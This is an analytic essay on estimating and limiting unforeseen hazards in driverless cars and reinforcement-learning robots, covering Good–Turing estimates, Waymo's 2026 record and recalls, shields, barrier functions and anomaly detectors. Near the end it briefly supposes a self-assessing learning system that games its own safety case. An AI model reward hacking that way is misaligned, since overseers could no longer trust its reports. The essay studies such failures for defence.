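The two cases look alike if the developers count only surprises, but they differ in how often surprises repeat. In the first, nearly everything has happened several times by the end of the test. In the second, nearly everything has happened once. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, turns this difference into an estimate. If testers record $N$ surprises, and $N_1$ of them belong to kinds that occurred exactly once, then

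$$\Pr(\text{the next surprise is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

This estimate works because a record picked at random from the $N$ has a chance of exactly $N_1/N$ of being the only one of its kind. If the order of the surprises doesn't matter, that record can be treated as the last to arrive, so $N_1/N$ also approximates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The argument doesn't require guessing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

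For Koopman's two cases, the expected numbers are these:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

In the second case, the developers see 990 kinds of hazard exactly once in a billion miles, or one for every 1.01 million miles. After they fix every hazard they have seen, they will encounter new ones at the same rate. The Good–Turing estimate therefore gives the rate of unseen hazards directly, even though 99,000 kinds remain and nobody has identified any of them.

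The calculation needs a car that stays the same during the test. If developers fix each kind the first time they see it, it doesn't repeat, and every surprise looks unique. They can then watch how fast new kinds arrive:

| Stretch of testing | New kinds, out of 100 | New kinds, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 million miles | 63 | 100 |
| Second 100 million | 23 | 100 |
| Fifth 100 million | 1 | 100 |
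| Tenth 100 million | 0 | 99 |

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends this measure for driverless cars. Software engineers have used similar curves for more than 40 years to decide when a program has few enough bugs to sell. The post separates true surprises, which reveal a gap in the requirements, from ordinary bugs, where developers knew what the software should do but got it wrong. A car that meets a surprise every hour in testing will probably do the same in service, at least at first.

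### Frequency without severity

Developers can estimate how often new kinds of surprise will occur without knowing what they will be. If they expect a new kind every 1.01 million miles, they still can't tell whether to improve the brakes, the cameras or the maps. They can use the rate to decide whether to release the car, but only if they also know how bad a typical surprise is.

The same method can use the harm from kinds of surprise seen only once to estimate the harm from unseen kinds. This works tolerably when surprises are about equally serious. Suppose instead that, of the 100,000 kinds, 99,990 do 1 unit of harm each and ten do a million units each. The true average is about 101 units per surprise. The chance that any of the ten disasters occurs during a billion miles of testing is only about 9.5%, so the developers will most likely estimate the average at 1 unit. If one does occur,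 they will estimate it at about 1,000. The estimate would be right on average if the test were repeated many times, but it will be badly wrong in nearly every individual test. Extreme value methods don't help either if the disasters have different causes from anything in the sample.

Engineers can sometimes estimate how often unidentified hazards will appear, but not what they will be. They can estimate how severe the hazards will be only if rare disasters contribute little to the total harm. Frequency may be enough to assess a robot vacuum cleaner, but severity matters more for a machine that could kill many people at once.

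### Where the estimate breaks down

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on which surprises are counted as the same kind. If a car enters a closed lane on each of 11 roads, an engineer could record one kind of surprise that happened 11 times, which gives an estimate of 0, or 11 kinds that happened once each, which gives an estimate of 1. A sensible rule is to group two surprises together if the same fix would deal with both, but the engineer may not know whether it would until they try it.

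Events that nobody notices distort the estimate even more. The delivery robot's log has no record of blocked fire doors, so the estimate would be close to zero however many the robot had blocked. *Surprise Metrics* in effect makes the estimate conditional on "actually looking", and advises teams to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. This helps when an engineer can see that something is wrong, as when a car swerves for no apparent reason, but it doesn't help much when a robot waits quietly in the wrong place.

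The world can also change after the count. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a city with snow will meet hazards that could not have appeared in the old records. A rising rate of surprises can reveal the change, but only after some have happened.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the agent's own policy determines which situations it meets. Suppose the delivery robot uses the back corridor on one trip in 1,000, and retraining leads it to go that way every time. Everything that can go wrong in the corridor becomes 1,000 times as frequent, although the building has not changed and the old log mostly covers the lobby. Training can also make an agent seek out rare situations. Huck and colleagues' tester, for example, learned to trigger the emergency stop repeatedly, exploiting a loophole that an untrained agent would have met only occasionally. If the agent keeps learning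 in service, its engineers never have a fixed policy whose risk they can estimate, unless they freeze it for each test and repeat the test after each substantial change.

### Counting missing evidence as risk

Quantification is still useful, and engineers have a way to avoid mistaking ignorance for safety. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes the method used at Kodiak, a developer of self-driving trucks. Analysts split driving into scenarios and estimate how often the truck meets each one, how likely a collision is when it does, and how severe the collision would be. The method is Bayesian, and Smith stresses that a lack of evidence counts against the truck.

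Suppose analysts begin by treating every collision probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ encounters without a collision, their average estimate of that probability is $1/(n+2)$.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Sofa lying in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per million miles | 1,000 | 1 |
| Safe encounters in testing | 99,998 | 8 |
| Estimated chance of collision per encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
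| Estimated collisions per million miles | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The truck has never hit a sofa, and it meets sofas only a thousandth as often as it meets braking vehicles. But sofas contribute ten times as much to the estimated risk, because the team has so little evidence about them. If the truck avoids another 990 sofas in a realistic simulator, the estimated risk from sofas falls to 0.001 collisions per million miles. If the team had only counted collisions, it would have seen zero for both hazards and had no reason to test sofas.

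The result depends on the starting belief. Analysts who start with a belief weighted towards low probabilities, such as a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1, get estimates about a tenth as high for both scenarios, no matter how many more encounters go well. An outside reviewer should therefore examine the starting belief as closely as the data.

Kodiak also uses a program called BreakPoint that feeds realistic errors into the truck's software in simulation and searches for those that lead to a collision. According to Smith, it found that the truck could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles, a fault that would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving to appear once. Finding a previously unknown failure is useful, but this is the company's own account and doesn't include the overall risk figures. Tens of thousands of miles is also far less than the billions in Koopman's second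 case.

The table omits any scenario that nobody has listed, however carefully the analysts account for their ignorance about the listed ones. They can add a row for "everything else" and estimate its frequency from the rate of surprises that have occurred only once. They have to use judgement for its severity, and a cautious team would assume something worse than the surprises it has seen.

### The record of driverless fleets in 2026

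Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes, regardless of fault | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
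|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even for serious injuries, where the count is only three, the 95% interval extends to about nine, still 85% below the human figure. These crashes can have any cause, including ones Waymo's engineers had not thought of, so the comparison puts an upper limit on the combined risk from known and unknown hazards. This is a strong argument for measuring outcomes instead of waiting for a complete list of hazards.

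An independent study had similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

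The record is barely long enough to support a conclusion about deaths. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) reports one death in federal data from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car whose driver fled. The $3/n$ rule for failure-free tests therefore doesn't apply to the fleet's record. Even if this was the only death in all 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about one death per 57 million miles. If analysts exclude it because the Waymo car did not cause it, the bound is one per 90 million. Neither bound is low enough to show that the cars have a lower death rate than the rough human average of one per 100 million miles, although the serious-injury results make it likely.

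The comparison also holds only for similar driving. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that IIHS studied, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers injury rates because fewer people can be hurt.

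One of the fleet's most persistent problems began in early April 2026, when Waymo cars started driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways over the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9 alone. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

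The 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the injury statistics. Three of them happened on one day, which casts doubt on the assumption that trials are independent. At the earlier rate of eight in 37 days, the chance of three or more on any given day is about 1 in 700. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, others may well misread it too. A statistical test that treats every mile as independent will then overstate how much evidence the fleet has gathered.

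Other recalls also followed unusual situations. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). A second recall in November followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Each element of that scene is ordinary, and Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many edge cases are new combinations of familiar things, and that there are too many for any company to catch them all.

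Everybody knows about construction zones, floods and police officers, but the developers did not know how their cars would behave in particular versions of them. Birkemeyer and colleagues had found that test scenarios covered temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites and closures, less than other features of driving. Closed lanes were a known hazard after the first 13 incidents, and the repeat shows that a hazard can be identified without being fixed. Similarly, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

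Koopman believes robotaxis are at least a decade from catching enough edge cases for the residual risk to be tolerable, if they ever do. The injury figures suggest this is too pessimistic for the streets where Waymo has driven most, since a fleet can miss many edge cases and still hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. His doubts are more convincing when a company expands into new conditions, because its earlier record doesn't cover them. In November, Waymo had no fix ready for closed freeway lanes and kept its cars off freeways throughout the country. That measure works without anyone having to predict which closure the cars would mishandle next.

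## Monitoring and fallback during operation

When Waymo kept its cars off freeways, it limited the harm from a fault it could not yet fix. Engineers can also give a machine protections that take effect within seconds. One kind checks every action before the machine carries it out. Another detects signs that conditions have changed and switches to a fallback, such as a simple program that stops the machine. A limit on safety violations in training cannot replace these protections, because it applies to the average and still allows individual violations.

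### How a shield is built

A shield checks each action against a safety rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. An agent learns to save energy within these rules.

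The shield comes from four steps:

1. Engineers write the rule as an automaton, a diagram of states in which some states mean that the controller has broken the rule.
2. They write a second automaton for what the environment can do, such as how far the water level can move in a second. This model lists possibilities and needs no probabilities.
3. A program combines the two into a game. In each round the environment makes any move the model allows and the controller picks an action. The program discards every state from which the environment could force a violation, however far ahead.
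4. In each remaining state, the shield permits only the actions that lead to another remaining state, whatever the environment does.

For the tank, the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later.

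A shield can limit the agent to a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is forbidden. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that many shields pick the replacement at random or always use the same fallback, which can waste time or reward. Their shield simulates a few steps ahead and picks a safe action with good prospects. In small grid worlds, even looking a short way ahead could be enough to find the best path.

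Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the written rule, during training or afterwards, however bad its policy is, and that the shield forbids no more than it has to, given the model. Both proofs assume that the shield receives correct observations and that the environment does only what the model allows. If a burst pipe poured 5 litres a second into the tank, the tank could overflow and the proof would still be valid. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because no controller could guard against every conceivable event.

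### A correct shield in front of a fire door

Suppose a shield enforces the rule that the delivery robot must not exceed walking pace within half a metre of a person. The model contains the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. People approach at up to 2 metres per second, the robot's top speed is also 2 metres per second, and it needs up to a second to slow to walking pace. If the robot drives fast for one second and then slows down, the gap can shrink by 8 metres. The shield therefore permits fast driving only when the nearest person is at least 8.5 metres away. Standing still never breaks the rule, so the designer makes "stop" the fallback.

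In the back corridor, somebody walks towards the robot from 6 metres away. The policy proposes to drive on at full speed, and the shield replaces this with "stop". The robot halts in front of the fire door and stays there while the person stands and talks on the phone. If a fire breaks out, the robot will block the escape route. The shield followed its rule exactly and the log records a successful intervention, but the shield created this hazard, because the policy would have driven the robot past the door.

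The safety guarantee would not cover a person on a skateboard moving at 5 metres per second, because the model rules out that speed. However, a monitoring program can detect that the gap is shrinking faster than the model allows and raise an alarm. It cannot detect the blocked door this way, because the model contains no doors, so a blocked door does not contradict it.

### Shields that learn their model

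Newer shields often use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In one test, an agent without a shield never learned to avoid a pursuing adversary well, and its reward stayed low. The software can generate its model automatically from the simulated environment because a simulator's rules are already written down, which is not true of a real building.

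An engineer can estimate the probabilities from data instead, but relying on single best estimates undermines the guarantee. Suppose the robot has turned on a wet floor 50 times without sliding. The best estimate of the chance of a slide is zero, while the 95% upper bound is about 6%. With a threshold of 1%, a shield that uses the best estimate permits the turn, while one that uses the upper bound forbids it until the robot has made about 300 turns without a slide. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by using a range for each probability. Its shield guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the agent will satisfy the rule with at least the required probability.

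Shields can also improve during learning. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield that updated its model as the agent explored led to about as many violations in most environments as one that had the true model from the start. More data makes the model's probabilities more accurate, but it does not add missing states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break its safety rule if the model's structure differs from the real environment's.

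### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind usually needs a finite list of states. For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is zero or more when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is not. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. Every command $u$ must satisfy the inequality

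$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+B(x)u\bigr)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $B$ describes the effect of a command. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The constant $\alpha$ is positive, so the system may approach the edge of the safe region quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is close.

Suppose the robot must always stay at least half a metre from people, a stricter rule than the earlier one. If $d$ is the distance, then $h=d-0.5$. When the robot drives straight at a person at speed $v$ and the person approaches at speed $w$, the gap closes at $v+w$, and the inequality becomes

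$$v\le\alpha(d-0.5)-w$$

With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the robot's highest permitted speeds, in metres per second, are these:

| Distance | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | −0.5 (backs away) |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 (backs away) |

A safety filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy outputs. If the policy outputs a speed of 2 metres per second when the robot is 1.5 metres from a person standing still, the robot drives at 1 metre per second.

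The guarantee, called forward invariance, is that a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it (*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, 2026). The inequality implies $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are correct. On a wet floor, for example, the robot may keep sliding after the filter commands a stop. The guarantee also requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but a real controller acts at intervals. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives a version for discrete time steps, written here as $h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_k)$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

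At least one permitted command must also exist. The robot in the last row of the table has to reverse at 1 metre per second, which it cannot do if there is a wall behind it. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where such conflicts between safety and the machine's physical limits arise in systems with linear equations. Kushwaha and Biron list these conflicts as an open problem for learned policies, along with deadlock, in which a machine stays safe but stops making progress.

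### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A trained policy produces an action for any input, even one unlike its training data. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to detect such inputs so that a fallback can take over. It scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how much these alarms help. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 attempts with each change. They recorded a critical event if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. For each critical event, they replayed the attempt and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments until the event no longer happened. An alarm counted as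 timely only if it came before the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented the event.

The three detectors compared single states with stored ones, predicted sequences of states, or predicted the result of each action. The third was the best on average:

| Change | Critical events | Preventable by freezing | Timely alarms | Harmless attempts with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
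| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving by itself | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

On average, the three detectors gave timely alarms for 52% to 65% of critical events and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of harmless attempts. They did much better on a standard machine-learning measure, scoring a time step from a changed task higher than one from the normal task about 90% of the time. That measure does not reflect whether an alarm comes in time or whether the change is dangerous.

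Part of the shortfall came from the fallback, because freezing could not prevent every critical event. The published rates match counts out of all critical events, including those that freezing could not prevent. For the moving box, 29% therefore means about 20 of 68 events. Freezing could have prevented only 27 of them, so a better detector could have added at most seven. For the heavy box, the shortfall came from the detector, which caught about 13 of the 30 events in time, although freezing could have prevented them all. The arm has to lift a heavy box before its weight shows in the data.

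False alarms are also a burden in normal operation. Haider and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of normal time steps would trigger an alarm. If the delivery robot had the same false-alarm rate on its 40-second lobby trip, with one check per second and independent errors, about a third of normal trips would include at least one false alarm.

Later work has not removed these problems. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new signal that compares how likely a change of state is with how likely its reverse is. The comparison gave no added advantage in detection. The paper warns that missed alarms can let dangerous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts.

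### Faults that leave the readings looking normal

Some faults don't produce unusual readings. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes begin to respond two seconds late. The relation between command and speed changes, but commands and speeds may each take the same values as often as before, so a detector that checks only those values detects nothing unusual.

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, study faults of this kind, which they call unknown unknowns. They built eight benchmarks with ordinary anomalies in both the training and test data, but unknown unknowns only in the test data. Six use simulations of drones (UAVEMA and UAVSimG), an aircraft (F8Stuck and F8Slow), and automated insulin delivery (AIDPhantom and AIDCartridge). The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked drug-delivery tube and the other of epileptic seizures.

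The SPIE-AD method fits a short set of equations to each stretch of sensor data and compares the coefficients with those from normal operation. It raises an alarm when the coefficients fall outside a range that covers most normal stretches, so it needs no examples of faults. It beat the other methods on all eight benchmarks. Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an online summary of the SPIE-AD study, gives F1 scores for six of them. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults detected, and a perfect score is 100.

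| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| UAVEMA | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| UAVSimG | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| F8Stuck | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| AIDCartridge | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked tube (real) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Seizures (real) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The scores are much lower on real data. An F1 score of 70 could mean that three in ten alarms are false and the method misses three in ten faults.

Banerjee and Gupta also found that many of the high scores reported for earlier methods came from lenient testing. Under a practice called point adjustment, a detector that raises an alarm at any moment during a fault gets credit for the whole fault. An alarm in the last second of a 100-second fault counts as full detection, although it may be too late to prevent an accident. Some researchers also tuned the alarm threshold on the test data. With both practices, even untrained methods could match or beat trained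 ones, and the existing methods did much worse on the new benchmarks when neither practice was used.

"Unknown unknowns" has a narrower meaning here than in the group's earlier work. In *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) used the term for any operating scenario that design and validation had not accounted for. A blocked fire door fits that definition, but the robot's motors, brakes and sensors work normally while it waits there, so the fitted equations don't change and SPIE-AD would raise no alarm.

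### Warnings before an accident

Accidents are too rare to serve as an early warning, so operators also track leading indicators, which tend to change before anybody gets hurt. One example is the incidents in which Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes without hitting anything. For drones, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2026) uses more than 5,000 simulated flights to study whether erratic control signals are linked to unsafe flight. A program that measures these signals could supervise flights.

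The delivery robot's manager could count how often the shield intervenes. If it intervenes on 20 of 1,000 trips in one month and 60 of 1,000 in the next, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Injury counts would take years to reveal the change. If one injury follows every 1,000 interventions on average, the manager would expect an injury about every four years at the old rate and every year and a half at the new one.

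An indicator can also mislead. Interventions may drop because the robot drives more carefully, or because its scanner has stopped detecting some people. The manager therefore needs an independent check, such as having someone walk towards the robot once a week. Engineers can also base an indicator on each assumption in the safety model. For example, if the model assumes that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, the robot could report everyone who does. Engineers could then use these reports to correct the shield's model and keep the safety case up to date during operation.

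Slow changes need a different response from sudden ones, because stopping the machine each time would not help if the building had changed permanently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends tracking the data as a whole over time. A lasting shift requires at least more training data, and probably full retraining.

### When stopping is dangerous

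A fallback needs a fail-safe state, which a machine can enter after a fault and remain in without causing harm. For many factory machines, switching off the power is enough. In Haider and colleagues' experiment, however, freezing the arm could not have prevented 47 of the 198 critical events. Of these, 41 involved the moving box, which can slide off a table whether or not the arm moves.

Cars have no such simple state at speed. Suppose a car is driving itself on a freeway at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, while the driver watches a film. A detector flags the lane markings as unfamiliar 120 metres before a closed lane. The software switches off and hands control to the driver, who needs eight seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer, but the car reaches the closure in four. The alarm was correct and early enough for a driver watching the road, but here the handover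 leaves nobody in control of the car.

Stopping in the lane would take eight seconds of firm braking and the full 120 metres, and would leave a stationary car on a freeway, where a driver behind may not react in time. A better fallback would keep control of the car, slow down gradually and move to the shoulder if there is room, while alerting the driver. A handover is safe only if the driver has enough time to prepare or the fallback can drive safely until the driver is ready. The 2025 review describes a self-driving planner that requests feedback from an expert driver when it is uncertain, and the same condition applies there.

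### The price of caution

Engineers can reduce missed dangers by assuming the worst, but a machine that treats everything as dangerous does little useful work. This trade-off is easy to measure in safety critics, which are neural networks that estimate the future harm from an action. An estimate that is too low can let a dangerous action through, so *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trained the critic to overestimate the chance of failure.

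For the delivery robot, the slower drive through the lobby earns a return of 60 with an expected 0.1 hazardous seconds, exactly the manager's limit. If the critic overestimates this cost by a fifth, the estimate rises to 0.12, over the limit, and the robot takes the corridor for a return of 50. Overestimating cost everywhere also obscures the differences between actions, so the policy gets less guidance about which are safer.

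Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, add caution mainly where the critic is uncertain. They calculate an uncertainty score $u$ for each recorded action and weight the extra caution by $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the action's predicted cost is above average. An action with $u=0$ gets no extra caution, while one with $u=3$ gets a weight of 1.4, or 2.8 if its predicted cost is above average. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost.

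| Task | No safety critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
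| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic recovered usefulness. On one button task, it earned 16% more reward than the conservative critic with 8% higher cost, and on the other, 19% more reward with 3% lower cost. The evidence for greater safety is weaker. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but their example is CarButton1, where they compare the new critic with an agent that had no safety critic. Both older critics had lower costs than the new one on that task. The new critic had the lowest cost on three of the six tasks, and on CarButton2 its cost was 56% above the standard critic's. Most of its differences from the conservative critic are small compared with the variation in the results.

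The new critic estimated the direction in which cost rises much more accurately, with an error of 0.10 on CarGoal2 compared with 0.58 for the standard critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. For the most uncertain situations, the method estimates cost from similar situations where the critic's uncertainty is low. Without this step, costs were higher on all six tasks. The step works when danger changes gradually between similar situations. But a spot in front of a fire door looks much like the spot two metres further along the corridor, and the method would give it the same low cost.

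## Can a system's safety be specified before it is deployed?

Engineers build or train shields, monitors and safety critics in advance, so these protections are limited by what the engineers knew at the time. Some researchers argue that nobody can specify the safety of a learning system beforehand, so the system must be able to adapt. Others want a much more explicit specification and a proof that the system meets it.

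### Safety-I and Safety-II

Bragg and Habli argued in 2018 that constraints fixed during design can't assure a learning system's safety throughout its life. A conventional safety case rests on engineers' predictions, made during design, about how the system will behave and what it will interact with. Engineers derive constraints from those predictions, and the case is valid only while the predictions hold. A program that learns from experience may make different choices over time, so Bragg and Habli conclude that engineers can't foresee all its failure modes.

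The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and his colleagues distinguish between Safety-I and Safety-II. Safety-I assumes that accidents happen because particular components fail in identifiable ways, and it aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right, which depends on adjusting to conditions that nobody predicted. People make such adjustments all the time. For example, a hospital porter with no written rule about fire doors will still move a trolley when somebody points out that it is blocking one.

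Under Safety-I, engineers who learn about the blocked fire door give the delivery robot a rule against waiting there. That rule doesn't help when builders close the usual exit and everyone has to leave through the loading bay. Under Safety-II, the engineers would want a robot that gets out of people's way wherever they need to go.

Bragg and Habli support the claim that a reinforcement learning system is acceptably safe with four narrower claims:

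1. The system is in a safe configuration.
2. It can reconfigure safely, which means that it changes its behaviour in response to rewards and costs without introducing new hazardous behaviour.
3. If it can't do that, it can make a safe transition out of normal operation.
4. The state it then enters is fail-safe.

They leave the evidence for these claims to later work. They also argue that excessive constraints may reduce safety. A system that has to shut down at the first sign of trouble can't respond in a better way. An agent that can never do anything wrong may not learn what is dangerous, and it is restricted to its designers' idea of safety, which may be too pessimistic.

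San Francisco's robotaxis provide some evidence for this. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes cars that stop in the road when they can't handle a situation safely. Stopping lowers a car's own risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. The city's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and the fire department later raised the count to 74, although nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person. A cautious rule can therefore increase the danger to others, but fixing it doesn't necessarily require a car that adapts. Koopman and Widen suggest adding a constraint that a car must leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever the car's own estimate of the collision risk.

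### Frozen and adaptive policies

Bragg and Habli's premise doesn't hold for a policy that developers freeze after training, because such a policy keeps responding to each state in the same way. Its surroundings still change, though, so the original safety case can go out of date even if the software never changes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to the cars. Engineers can revise the software, test it and release a new version, so the machine doesn't have to adapt by itself.

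Self-adaptation adds its own risks. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a hazard that the checks missed, a robot that updated itself every night would have about a 31% chance of acquiring one within a year. With quarterly updates, the chance would be 0.4%, but the robot would keep its known faults for up to three months.

The claim of safe reconfiguration is the hardest of the four to support. Showing that a new behaviour is not hazardous requires a list of hazards or some other test for harm, but Bragg and Habli start from the premise that no such list can be complete. They suggest letting the system learn in simulation, where its mistakes hurt nobody, and acknowledge that the simulation may differ from the real environment.

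Learning also corrects only mistakes that produce a signal, and blocking the fire door produces none. Even when there is a signal, it may come too late. Bragg and Habli compare the agent to a child who learns from pain not to touch hot surfaces, but a robot could learn this way to keep escape routes clear only after somebody had been trapped in a fire.

Bragg and Habli also ask whether a system should update its own safety case as it learns. They point out that the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could not explain many of its moves, so people may need a machine's help to justify a learning system's choices. They call the idea "highly contentious", with good reason. A system that assesses itself will omit from its safety case anything missing from its model of the world. If its reward depends on the assessment, it may also learn to write persuasive safety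 cases instead of becoming safer, which would be another form of reward hacking.

### Dynamic safety cases

One compromise is to keep the safety case under human control but update it while the system operates. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed these "dynamic safety cases" in 2015. Bragg and Habli list three principles for them: compute confidence in the safety of current operations and revise the reasoning as it changes, make the safety infrastructure more formal, and divide the work between people and programs.

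For the delivery robot, the engineers might claim in the safety case that the robot meets somebody moving faster than 2 metres per second on at most one trip in 1,000. Before release, they support this with 3,000 trips on which it met nobody that fast, just enough for 95% confidence. Then a gym opens on the ground floor, and the robot meets four such people in 500 trips. If the claim were still true, the chance of meeting four or more would be at most about 0.2%. A program can do this calculation every night, mark the claim as unsupported and lower the robot's top speed. The engineers then decide whether to change the shield, the route or the claim.

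This works well for written assumptions, but if a safety case makes no claim about escape routes, the program has nothing to recalculate.

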